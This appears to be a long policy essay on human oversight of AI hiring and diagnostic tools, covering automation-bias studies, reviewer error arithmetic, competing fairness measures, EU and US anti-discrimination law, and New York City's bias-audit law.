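*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a well-known 2023 study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, with the first ten all correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The study shows how far people can defer to a machine, but not how often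 they do with a real product. In another 2023 study, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Newer trials use language models. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first choice of diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

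If the planted errors had no effect on the other three cases, the doctors' first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with errors. On this rough estimate, their accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points lower in those cases, despite their training.

Doctors may be more independent in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This suggests that the physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot, but the trial didn't test whether they would notice its mistakes.

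### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small loss. It did better than either alone where people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

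Those experiments mostly used older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, although this figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the results varied widely.

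An oversight rule adds a person to a system, so the person and the AI together have to be compared with the AI alone. These averages are unfavorable to human oversight wherever the tool is better than its reviewers, which is becoming more common. But they measure general performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent the most serious errors, and neither meta-analysis tests for that.

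Individual trials follow the same pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows* (Everett, Bunning and Chen), 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They were right 85% of the time when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the collaboration still didn't prove better than the AI alone.

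Human overseers do sometimes catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers who check whether court files meet a list of legal requirements in cases where the defendant has not responded. The AI assistant alone was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they were more accurate than the assistant alone. This is probably because they could check its answers against the file. A recruiter can likewise check whether a hiring tool has missed a job on a CV, but can't check its prediction of how well someone will work.

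Overseers of AI agents have a harder task. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a team of agents on three experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The agents caught many errors themselves, so the errors the human didn't detect weren't all failures of oversight. The human also noticed things the agents had overlooked, such as measurements drifting towards the wrong structure in the sample. Agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human was useful for judging whether the results made physical sense.

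### What review does to the number of errors

An employer needs to know how often reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as how often they catch errors. Suppose a tool gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong, which is 500 errors. Reviewers correct 40% of these, or 200, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions. That adds 190 new errors, so the total falls only from 500 to 490. At three minutes a case, the review takes 500 hours, or 50 hours for each net error removed.

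Human review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. For a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. The reviewers in this example are 20 times as likely, so they barely help. If the provider improves the tool so that it is wrong only 2% of the time, the required ratio rises to 49, and the same reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

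Real experts can be much worse at telling wrong decisions from right ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, but also with 10% of the correct ratings. The last row of the table shows what would happen if reviewers disagreed at those rates and overturned every decision they disagreed with.

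| Tool's error rate | Reviewers | Errors before | Corrected | Created | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Catch 40%, wrongly overturn 2% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 2% | Catch 40%, wrongly overturn 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| 5% | Catch 44%, wrongly overturn 10% | 500 | 220 | 950 | 1,230 |

In practice people don't act on every doubt, so the last figure is a worst case.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose the recruiters review only the 8,000 rejections, 250 of which are wrong. At the original rates, they invite 100 applicants who deserved an interview and 155 who didn't, so errors rise from 250 to 305. An employer with interview time to spare might still prefer this result, as would the 100 applicants. Judging whether oversight works therefore requires deciding which errors it is meant to prevent.

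### What helps

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But people who have already decided may also dismiss good advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second did no better than those who saw it first.

Planted errors like those in AESIA's forced-error mode let an employer measure what share of errors its overseers catch, and they give overseers the feedback that participants in the JRC study said they lacked. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of planted errors when the rating was off by four points but only 29% when it was off by two, so an employer that plants only glaring mistakes will overestimate how well its overseers perform. It is less clear that practice makes people better overseers. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine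 reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

**Warning about doubtful cases.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). A wrong green light could presumably make doctors' answers worse, so the benefit depends heavily on whether the rating models miss the same errors as ChatGPT-5.1.

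Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. For example, a hiring tool's output is easy to check if it highlights where in the CV it found each job, but not if it states that a candidate has "strong potential".

The evidence for limiting caseload is indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people skip checks most when they are under mental strain, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they defer more when an output is harder to verify. TechDispatch (2025), a paper on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends stable and fair working conditions. None of these sources gives a maximum number of applications per hour. An employer could find one by planting errors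 at 20, 40 and 60 applications an hour and seeing when the catch rate drops.

Selecting doubtful cases for review can remove more errors in less time. Suppose the employer can identify 1,000 doubtful cases that contain half of the tool's 500 errors. Reviewers with the same abilities would correct 100 of those 250 errors and wrongly overturn 15 of the 750 correct decisions. Total errors would fall from 500 to 415 after 50 hours of work, compared with 490 after 500 hours. Reviewers could use some of the time saved to read each doubtful file more carefully.

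Selection alone leaves the other 250 errors uncorrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food assistance payments, suggests keeping some ordinary review as well. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that an AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions met their target. Perfect reviewers raised the number to 21, but adding ordinary review with the correction rate still at 60% raised it to 24.

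A 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that, unless the radiologists' mistakes in using AI could be corrected, it was best to give most cases to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI assistance. The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this is only a correlation. Under the AI Act, somebody would still have to be able to override the decisions that the employer left to the tool.

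### Accountability and dignity

Some defenders of human oversight would keep it even if it corrected few errors. One reason is dignity, since people often find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics or individual circumstances need human judgement. Another reason is accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for keeping a system under human control: its behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and that behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it.

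Both are good reasons to involve people, but they don't support every kind of oversight. A recruiter who approves 60 rejections an hour isn't considering anyone's circumstances, so her review gives applicants little dignity. The dignity argument is stronger for review on request, where a person spends 15 minutes on one file and can hear the applicant's side. This kind of review may be worth doing even if it hardly changes the total number of errors.

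Accountability doesn't require a person to check each decision either. The manager who chose the tool, set the workload and saw the test results had more influence over the errors than any recruiter, and can answer for them.

### Blaming the overseer

The blame often falls on the person closest to the decision. In 2020 Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put the system into use.

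The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people who chose it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers.

If four recruiters share the 10,000 cases and miss 300 of the tool's errors, each misses about 75 a year. Any one of these misses looks careless afterwards, because the correct information was in the CV. But an employer that has measured a catch rate of 40% knows that about 300 errors will get through, and chose to use the tool anyway. It is fair to blame a recruiter who had time to read the files but approved them without opening them. A recruiter who worked as instructed and missed errors at the usual rate may owe the applicant an explanation, as Baum and colleagues argue, but the employer is responsible for the result.

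An investigator needs records of overseers' workload, reading times and the share of errors they catch to tell these cases apart. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that an inspector can see whether a firm has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether she can catch errors. Records of her training and authority can therefore make the firm look compliant and a missed error look like her fault.

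## Fairness and its competing measures

Checking whether a scoring tool favours one group over another requires comparing results across many applicants, which can be done in several ways. The common measures often disagree, and statisticians have proved that a tool can rarely satisfy all of them at once.

### The main measures

Suppose the 10,000 applicants belong to two groups. Group A has 6,000 applicants, of whom 1,800 are suitable for the job. Group B has 4,000, of whom 800 are suitable. With the tool's help, the employer invites 1,320 people from A, including 792 suitable ones, and 680 from B, including 408 suitable ones.

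| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | invited ÷ all applicants | 22% | 17% |
| True positive rate | suitable people invited ÷ all suitable people | 44% | 51% |
| False positive rate | unsuitable people invited ÷ all unsuitable people | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Precision | suitable people invited ÷ all invited | 60% | 60% |

Under each measure, fairness means that the figure is the same in both groups. B is worse off by selection rate, with an impact ratio of 0.77 (17 ÷ 22). A is worse off by true positive rate, because a suitable applicant has a 44% chance of an interview in A and a 51% chance in B. Precision is equal, so an invitation is equally good evidence of suitability in either group.

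The false positive rate is harder to interpret. Unsuitable applicants from group A get an interview more often, which is good for them, but in a criminal court a false positive can mean jail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

Calibration applies to the scores rather than the invitations. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, regardless of group. If 70% of the A applicants who score 80 are suitable, so are 70% of the B applicants who score 80. A calibrated score can still lead to unequal precision. If A's invited applicants mostly score 90 and B's mostly score 72, a larger share of A's will be suitable.

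### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, the score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims were correct, and that the first follows from the second when the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the predicted outcome. In the hiring example, the base rate is 30% in A and 20% in B.

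The proof takes only a few steps. Let p be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the precision. In a group of N applicants, the employer invites TPR × p × N suitable people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unsuitable ones. By the definition of precision, it also invites (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unsuitable people for every suitable one. Combining these gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

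The false positive rate for A is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.44, or 12.6%. For B, it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.51, or 8.5%. If precision and the true positive rate were the same in both groups, only the first term would differ, and A's false positive rate would have to be 1.7 times B's. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, if the tool never selects an unsuitable person, or if it selects nobody suitable, which would make it useless.

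In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

A group's selection rate also depends on these measures, and equals p × TPR ÷ PPV. If the employer gives suitable people in both groups the same chance of being invited and keeps precision at 60%, the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, 0.67, which is worse for B than before. If it instead invites 20% of each group, it drops 120 people from A, 60 of them suitable, and adds 120 from B, 54 of them suitable.

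| Policy | Selection rate (A, B) | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 22%, 17% | 44%, 51% | 12.6%, 8.5% | 60%, 60% |
| Equal true positive rates and precision | 23.1%, 15.4% | 46.2%, 46.2% | 13.2%, 7.7% | 60%, 60% |
| Equal selection rates | 20%, 20% | 40.7%, 57.8% | 11.1%, 10.6% | 61%, 57.8% |

With equal selection rates, the employer loses only six suitable interviewees out of 1,200, but suitable applicants from A now have a much lower chance of an interview than those from B.

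*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Its three conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score for suitable people in both groups, and the same average score for unsuitable people in both groups. Its version of calibration is slightly stricter because it requires, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 be suitable.

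Call the average score of suitable people x and that of unsuitable people y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. Rearranged, y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). For A this means y = 0.429 × (1 − x), and for B it means y = 0.25 × (1 − x). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that the tool predicts perfectly. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the groups to have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their proof also applies to scores that people assign.

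### Replies to the impossibility results

The conflict matters less when the groups' base rates are close or the tool predicts more accurately. If the base rates were 30% and 29%, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates would have a false positive rate only about 5% higher for one group than for the other. If precision rose to 90% and the tool still found 46.2% of the suitable people in each group, the false positive rates would be 2.2% and 1.3%, instead of 13.2% and 7.7%.

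Another reply is that some of the measures aren't worth satisfying. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One problem is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else applies. If 4,000 clearly unqualified candidates from A applied and the tool rejected them all, A's false positive rate would fall from 12.6% to 6.4%, although nothing had changed for anyone else. Selection rates have the same weakness. A's would fall to 13.2%, making A the group with the low impact ratio, at 0.78.

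Calibration isn't a sufficient test either. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) cites research showing that someone can make a score look calibrated by ignoring information, and compares this with redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. If 30% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B are suitable, a crude hiring tool could give everyone from A a score of 30 and everyone from B a score of 20. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but an employer that invited only the highest scorers would invite nobody from B.

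Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. She thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and university admissions, where the law may require them, but are hard to justify for predicting crime. I would add that equal rates aren't a sufficient test even in hiring, because an employer could meet them by inviting people from one group at random.

### Doubt about who is suitable

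All of these measures except selection rates require the employer to know who is suitable. The employer never finds out whether the 8,000 people it rejects were suitable, so the provider has to use a substitute, such as managers' past ratings of the people they hired. COMPAS has a similar problem because the data record new arrests rather than new crimes, so heavier policing of one group would raise that group's apparent base rate.

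Suppose the managers underrated people from B, and 1,200 of its applicants are really suitable, not 800. Of the 400 that the ratings missed, the employer invited 72. The base rate is then 30% in both groups, and the other figures change too:

| | Group A | Group B, by the ratings | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 1,800 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Suitable people invited | 792 | 408 | 480 |
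| True positive rate | 44% | 51% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 71% |

Suitable applicants from B were actually less likely than those from A to get an interview, although the ratings showed the opposite. Precision was higher in B, which suggests that its applicants also had to be better to get one. The identity still holds, but the managers created the difference in base rates that made the measures conflict. An auditor with only the ratings could not detect this.

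This is a good reason to look at selection rates even when another measure seems more sophisticated. A low impact ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, but calculating it doesn't depend on a record of who was suitable, which may be biased.

### Bias checks under the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Its data sets must also be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Article 10 doesn't name a measure of fairness or set an acceptable gap. The provider of the applicant-scoring tool could therefore test for equal precision, find that it is 60% for both groups, and never calculate the impact ratio.

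To compare how a system treats different ethnic groups, a firm needs to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data, along with health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not in this category, so a provider can compare men with women more easily. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. Legislators wanted providers to be able to start checking for bias before the high-risk requirements apply. Article 4a does not require the newly added firms to check for bias.

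The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires this and adds conditions that affect how a firm can test its tool:

- Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the task. The provider might first have to try invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. These can reveal a reaction to names, but not whether the tool penalises postcodes where one ethnic group tends to live.
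- Other parties must not receive or access the data. Read literally, this stops an employer from sending its applicants' ethnicity to the provider, so the firm that has the applicants and the firm that can repair the tool have to work separately.
- The firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. An inspector who arrives later may be able to read the results but not recalculate them.

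The firm must also restrict access, apply safeguards such as pseudonyms, and record why it needed the data.

The harmonised standard on bias, prEN 18283, is supposed to explain how to carry out these checks. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists a draft dated November 2026. According to its public summary, the standard will provide concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in the design of algorithms. This includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the standard relied on that criterion alone, a firm could treat a gap between groups as acceptable by leaving it out of its specification. But the summary refers to the context of the AI Act, so the full text may well require firms to look for discrimination whether or not their specifications mention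 it.

Until the standard is ready, firms can use a 2024 technical specification on unwanted bias in classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). *Standardised bias*, an article on the EU's standards bodies, points out that this document is not a standard, so firms that follow it get no presumption of conformity.

### EU equality law and fixed numbers

Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that no single metric can capture this test. Judges decide case by case which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, how large a gap has to be and what evidence counts. The paper presents much of this flexibility as deliberate,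 because it lets courts respond to context and social change.

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition. On its face, the gap did not appear large enough to the Court to indicate sex discrimination, but the Court added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. A metric that uses a single year's hiring data cannot show whether a gap has persisted.

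The result even depends on which outcome is compared. The applicant-scoring tool has an impact ratio of 0.77 for invitations, but it rejects 78% of A and 83% of B, a ratio of 0.94, which looks harmless.

Wachter and colleagues propose a common starting point for courts, called conditional demographic disparity. An analyst compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, then repeats the comparison within relevant categories. B makes up 41.5% of the tool's rejections but only 34% of its invitations. Suppose the employer was filling two kinds of job:

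| Job | Invited from A | Invited from B |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 1,080 of 3,600 (30%) | 420 of 1,400 (30%) |
| Marketing | 240 of 2,400 (10%) | 260 of 2,600 (10%) |
| Total | 1,320 of 6,000 (22%) | 680 of 4,000 (17%) |

Within each job, the employer invites the same share of both groups. The whole gap arises because more of B's applicants applied for the marketing job, where competition was fiercer. That could be innocent, but if the employer's advertisements had steered people from B towards marketing, comparing applicants within each job would hide the discrimination. Someone has to judge whether job type is a legitimate category for the comparison, because this can't be determined from statistics.

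This is a strong argument against granting firms legal immunity for passing a single test, but it is less helpful to a provider, which has to decide what to build years before a court hears a case. A standard could address both concerns by requiring every provider to report the same figures, including the raw counts, without treating any of them as proof of fairness.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

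The United States has used a numerical measure of fairness in employment since the 1970s. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this ban also covers neutral practices that fall more heavily on one group, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. The company had required workers to have a high school diploma or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

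The four-fifths guideline seems to have come from a panel that advised California's fair employment agency in the early 1970s. Four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The caveat about small numbers also matters for New York City's bias audits.

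The applicant-scoring tool's ratio of 0.77 is below the line, but the employer would not automatically lose in court. Under a 1991 statute, the case would have three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

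The guideline is easy to satisfy without making a tool fairer. If the employer invited 16 more people from B and 16 fewer from A, the ratio would pass 0.8. The 1991 statute forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, but a provider could keep adjusting the tool's inputs until the ratio passed 0.8. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that courts apply such tests in retrospect, to decide whether a practice needs closer scrutiny, while developers treat them as a target to optimise. A provider that stops adjusting once the ratio reaches 0.8 may never find out why B's applicants scored lower.

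The ratio also becomes lax when most people pass. If a screening test accepts 95% of group A and 80% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.84, but people from group B are four times as likely to fail.

### The federal retreat

In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained how these rules might apply to AI hiring tools. The agency took the document down in January 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. That April, Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases less priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

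The most far-reaching step was a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). It calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It treats disparate impact as only a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination, and it requires an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An applicant would also have to prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost. Inviting equal shares of A and B might fail that test because it loses six suitable interviewees.

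The opinion's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The concern is real, as the example of an employer swapping 16 applicants to reach 0.8 shows. But an employer can also reduce a gap by removing a criterion that doesn't predict performance, which helps everyone the criterion wrongly excluded. The Office of Legal Counsel objects even to neutral changes if the motive is to alter the racial balance. If a provider sells the same tool in both markets, a correction it makes to comply with Article 10 could therefore look suspect to the US government.

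The opinion's criticism of the paperwork is better justified. The 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common kind of study showing that a hiring test predicts performance.

Other agencies soon acted on the opinion. In July 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC then approved a final rule rescinding them, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 December. The agency also voted that week to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex annually, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups and that the agency can still subpoena it for investigations. Kalpana Kotagal,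 who voted against the change, said it would make discrimination harder to prove.

The 1991 statute remains in force. Rejected applicants can still sue, and courts don't have to accept the Justice Department's reading. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stops calculating impact ratios because the government is no longer interested in them may have no defence ready when an applicant's lawyer calculates them.

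### Testing language models that write text

These measures all require a countable result, such as an invitation to interview. If a language model only scores CVs or recommends whom to interview, a tester can apply these measures, or change the name on a CV and see whether the answer changes, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. A model that writes a paragraph about each candidate is harder to test, because there is usually no single correct paragraph and so no true positive rate.

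One solution is to give the model questions with known answers. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. For example, a question might mention a man and a woman leaving a meeting and ask which of them is the secretary. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that regularly picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. Other versions state the answer, to test whether a stereotype can override the facts. The models tested in the paper were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype. Newer models do much better on these questions, but a good score is weak evidence of how a model will describe a real applicant.

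Another method compares free text directly. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's chatbots the same requests from users with different names, and had another language model judge whether the differences between the answers reflected harmful stereotypes. Fewer than 1% of the name-based differences did, though harmful stereotypes were more common in longer creative tasks such as writing a story. A model can judge far more text than people can, but it may share the biases it is supposed to detect, so people need to check a sample of its judgements.

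The provider of a hiring tool could adapt this method by summarising each of 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose the judge finds a clear difference in 60 pairs, with the woman's summary worse in 35 and the man's worse in 25. Chance alone could easily produce that split. The provider should also run some CVs twice under the same name to see how often the summaries differ anyway.

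A tool could pass this test and still treat groups unequally. For example, a model that ignores names could still describe a year of parental leave as a lack of commitment, which would affect more women than men. The provider would also need to compare summaries of real applications, where the groups differ in more than their names. To find out whether the wording matters, the provider could show recruiters the two versions, count whom they invite, and compare selection rates again.

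## New York City's bias audits

New York City has written one fairness measure, the impact ratio, into law. *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. It was the first law to mandate such audits for commercial software, and it took effect in July 2023 after two postponements.

### What employers must do

An employer may not use a covered tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. Before using the tool, the employer must publish on its website a summary of the results and the date it will start using the tool.

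Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A clear statement on the careers page is enough. The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one, according to the detailed rules in the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP)'s *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

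The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it, give the required notices and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants can still sue under other discrimination laws.

### The two calculations

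The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. For a tool that scores people, it is the group's "scoring rate" divided by the highest group's scoring rate. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who scored above the median for the whole sample.

The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, for each of seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for each of the 14 combinations of the two, so a complete audit contains 23 ratios. The law doesn't require figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

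The combinations can show a gap that the broader categories hide. In DCWP's example, an employer uses a tool to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

Using the median lets an auditor calculate the ratio without knowing whom each employer invited, but few employers invite exactly the top half. Suppose 3,000 of the 6,000 applicants in group A and 2,000 of the 4,000 in group B score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published ratio is 1.00. If B's scores cluster just above the median, an employer could still invite 22% of A and only 17% of B, as in the earlier example, for a ratio of 0.77. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors report the gap between groups at every possible cut-off score.

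### One invitation more or less

Impact ratios are unreliable when the numbers are small. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, 60 from one group and 40 from another, and invites 20 of them.

| Invited from the first group | Invited from the second group | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 20%, 20% | 1.00 |
| 13 of 60 | 7 of 40 | 21.7%, 17.5% | 0.81 |
| 14 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 23.3%, 15% | 0.64 |

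With 13 invitations for the first group and 7 for the second, the employer's ratio is just above the four-fifths guideline. Moving one invitation from the second group to the first lowers the ratio to 0.64, and moving one the other way makes the groups' invitation rates equal.

If the employer picked the 20 names at random, one group's ratio would still fall below 0.8 about 44% of the time. With 10,000 applicants and 2,000 invitations, in the same proportions, that would almost never happen. A ratio of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence of bias at a small firm and strong evidence at a large one, but the law doesn't require auditors to report a margin of error.

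Comparing many groups makes the problem worse. DCWP's example has 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If each had an even chance of scoring above the median, three or fewer would do so about 7% of the time, and the audit compares 14 groups. The highest rate, with which every other group's rate is compared, may also be partly due to luck.

DCWP tried to deal with small groups by letting auditors omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still report the group's size and rate. But the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group, not on its share of the total. In the "culture fit" example, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor can't omit their ratio of 1.00. If one fewer of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been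 0.67. In an audit of 10,000 people, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 199, which is large enough to reveal a serious gap.

### Few audits, and no way to tell why

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

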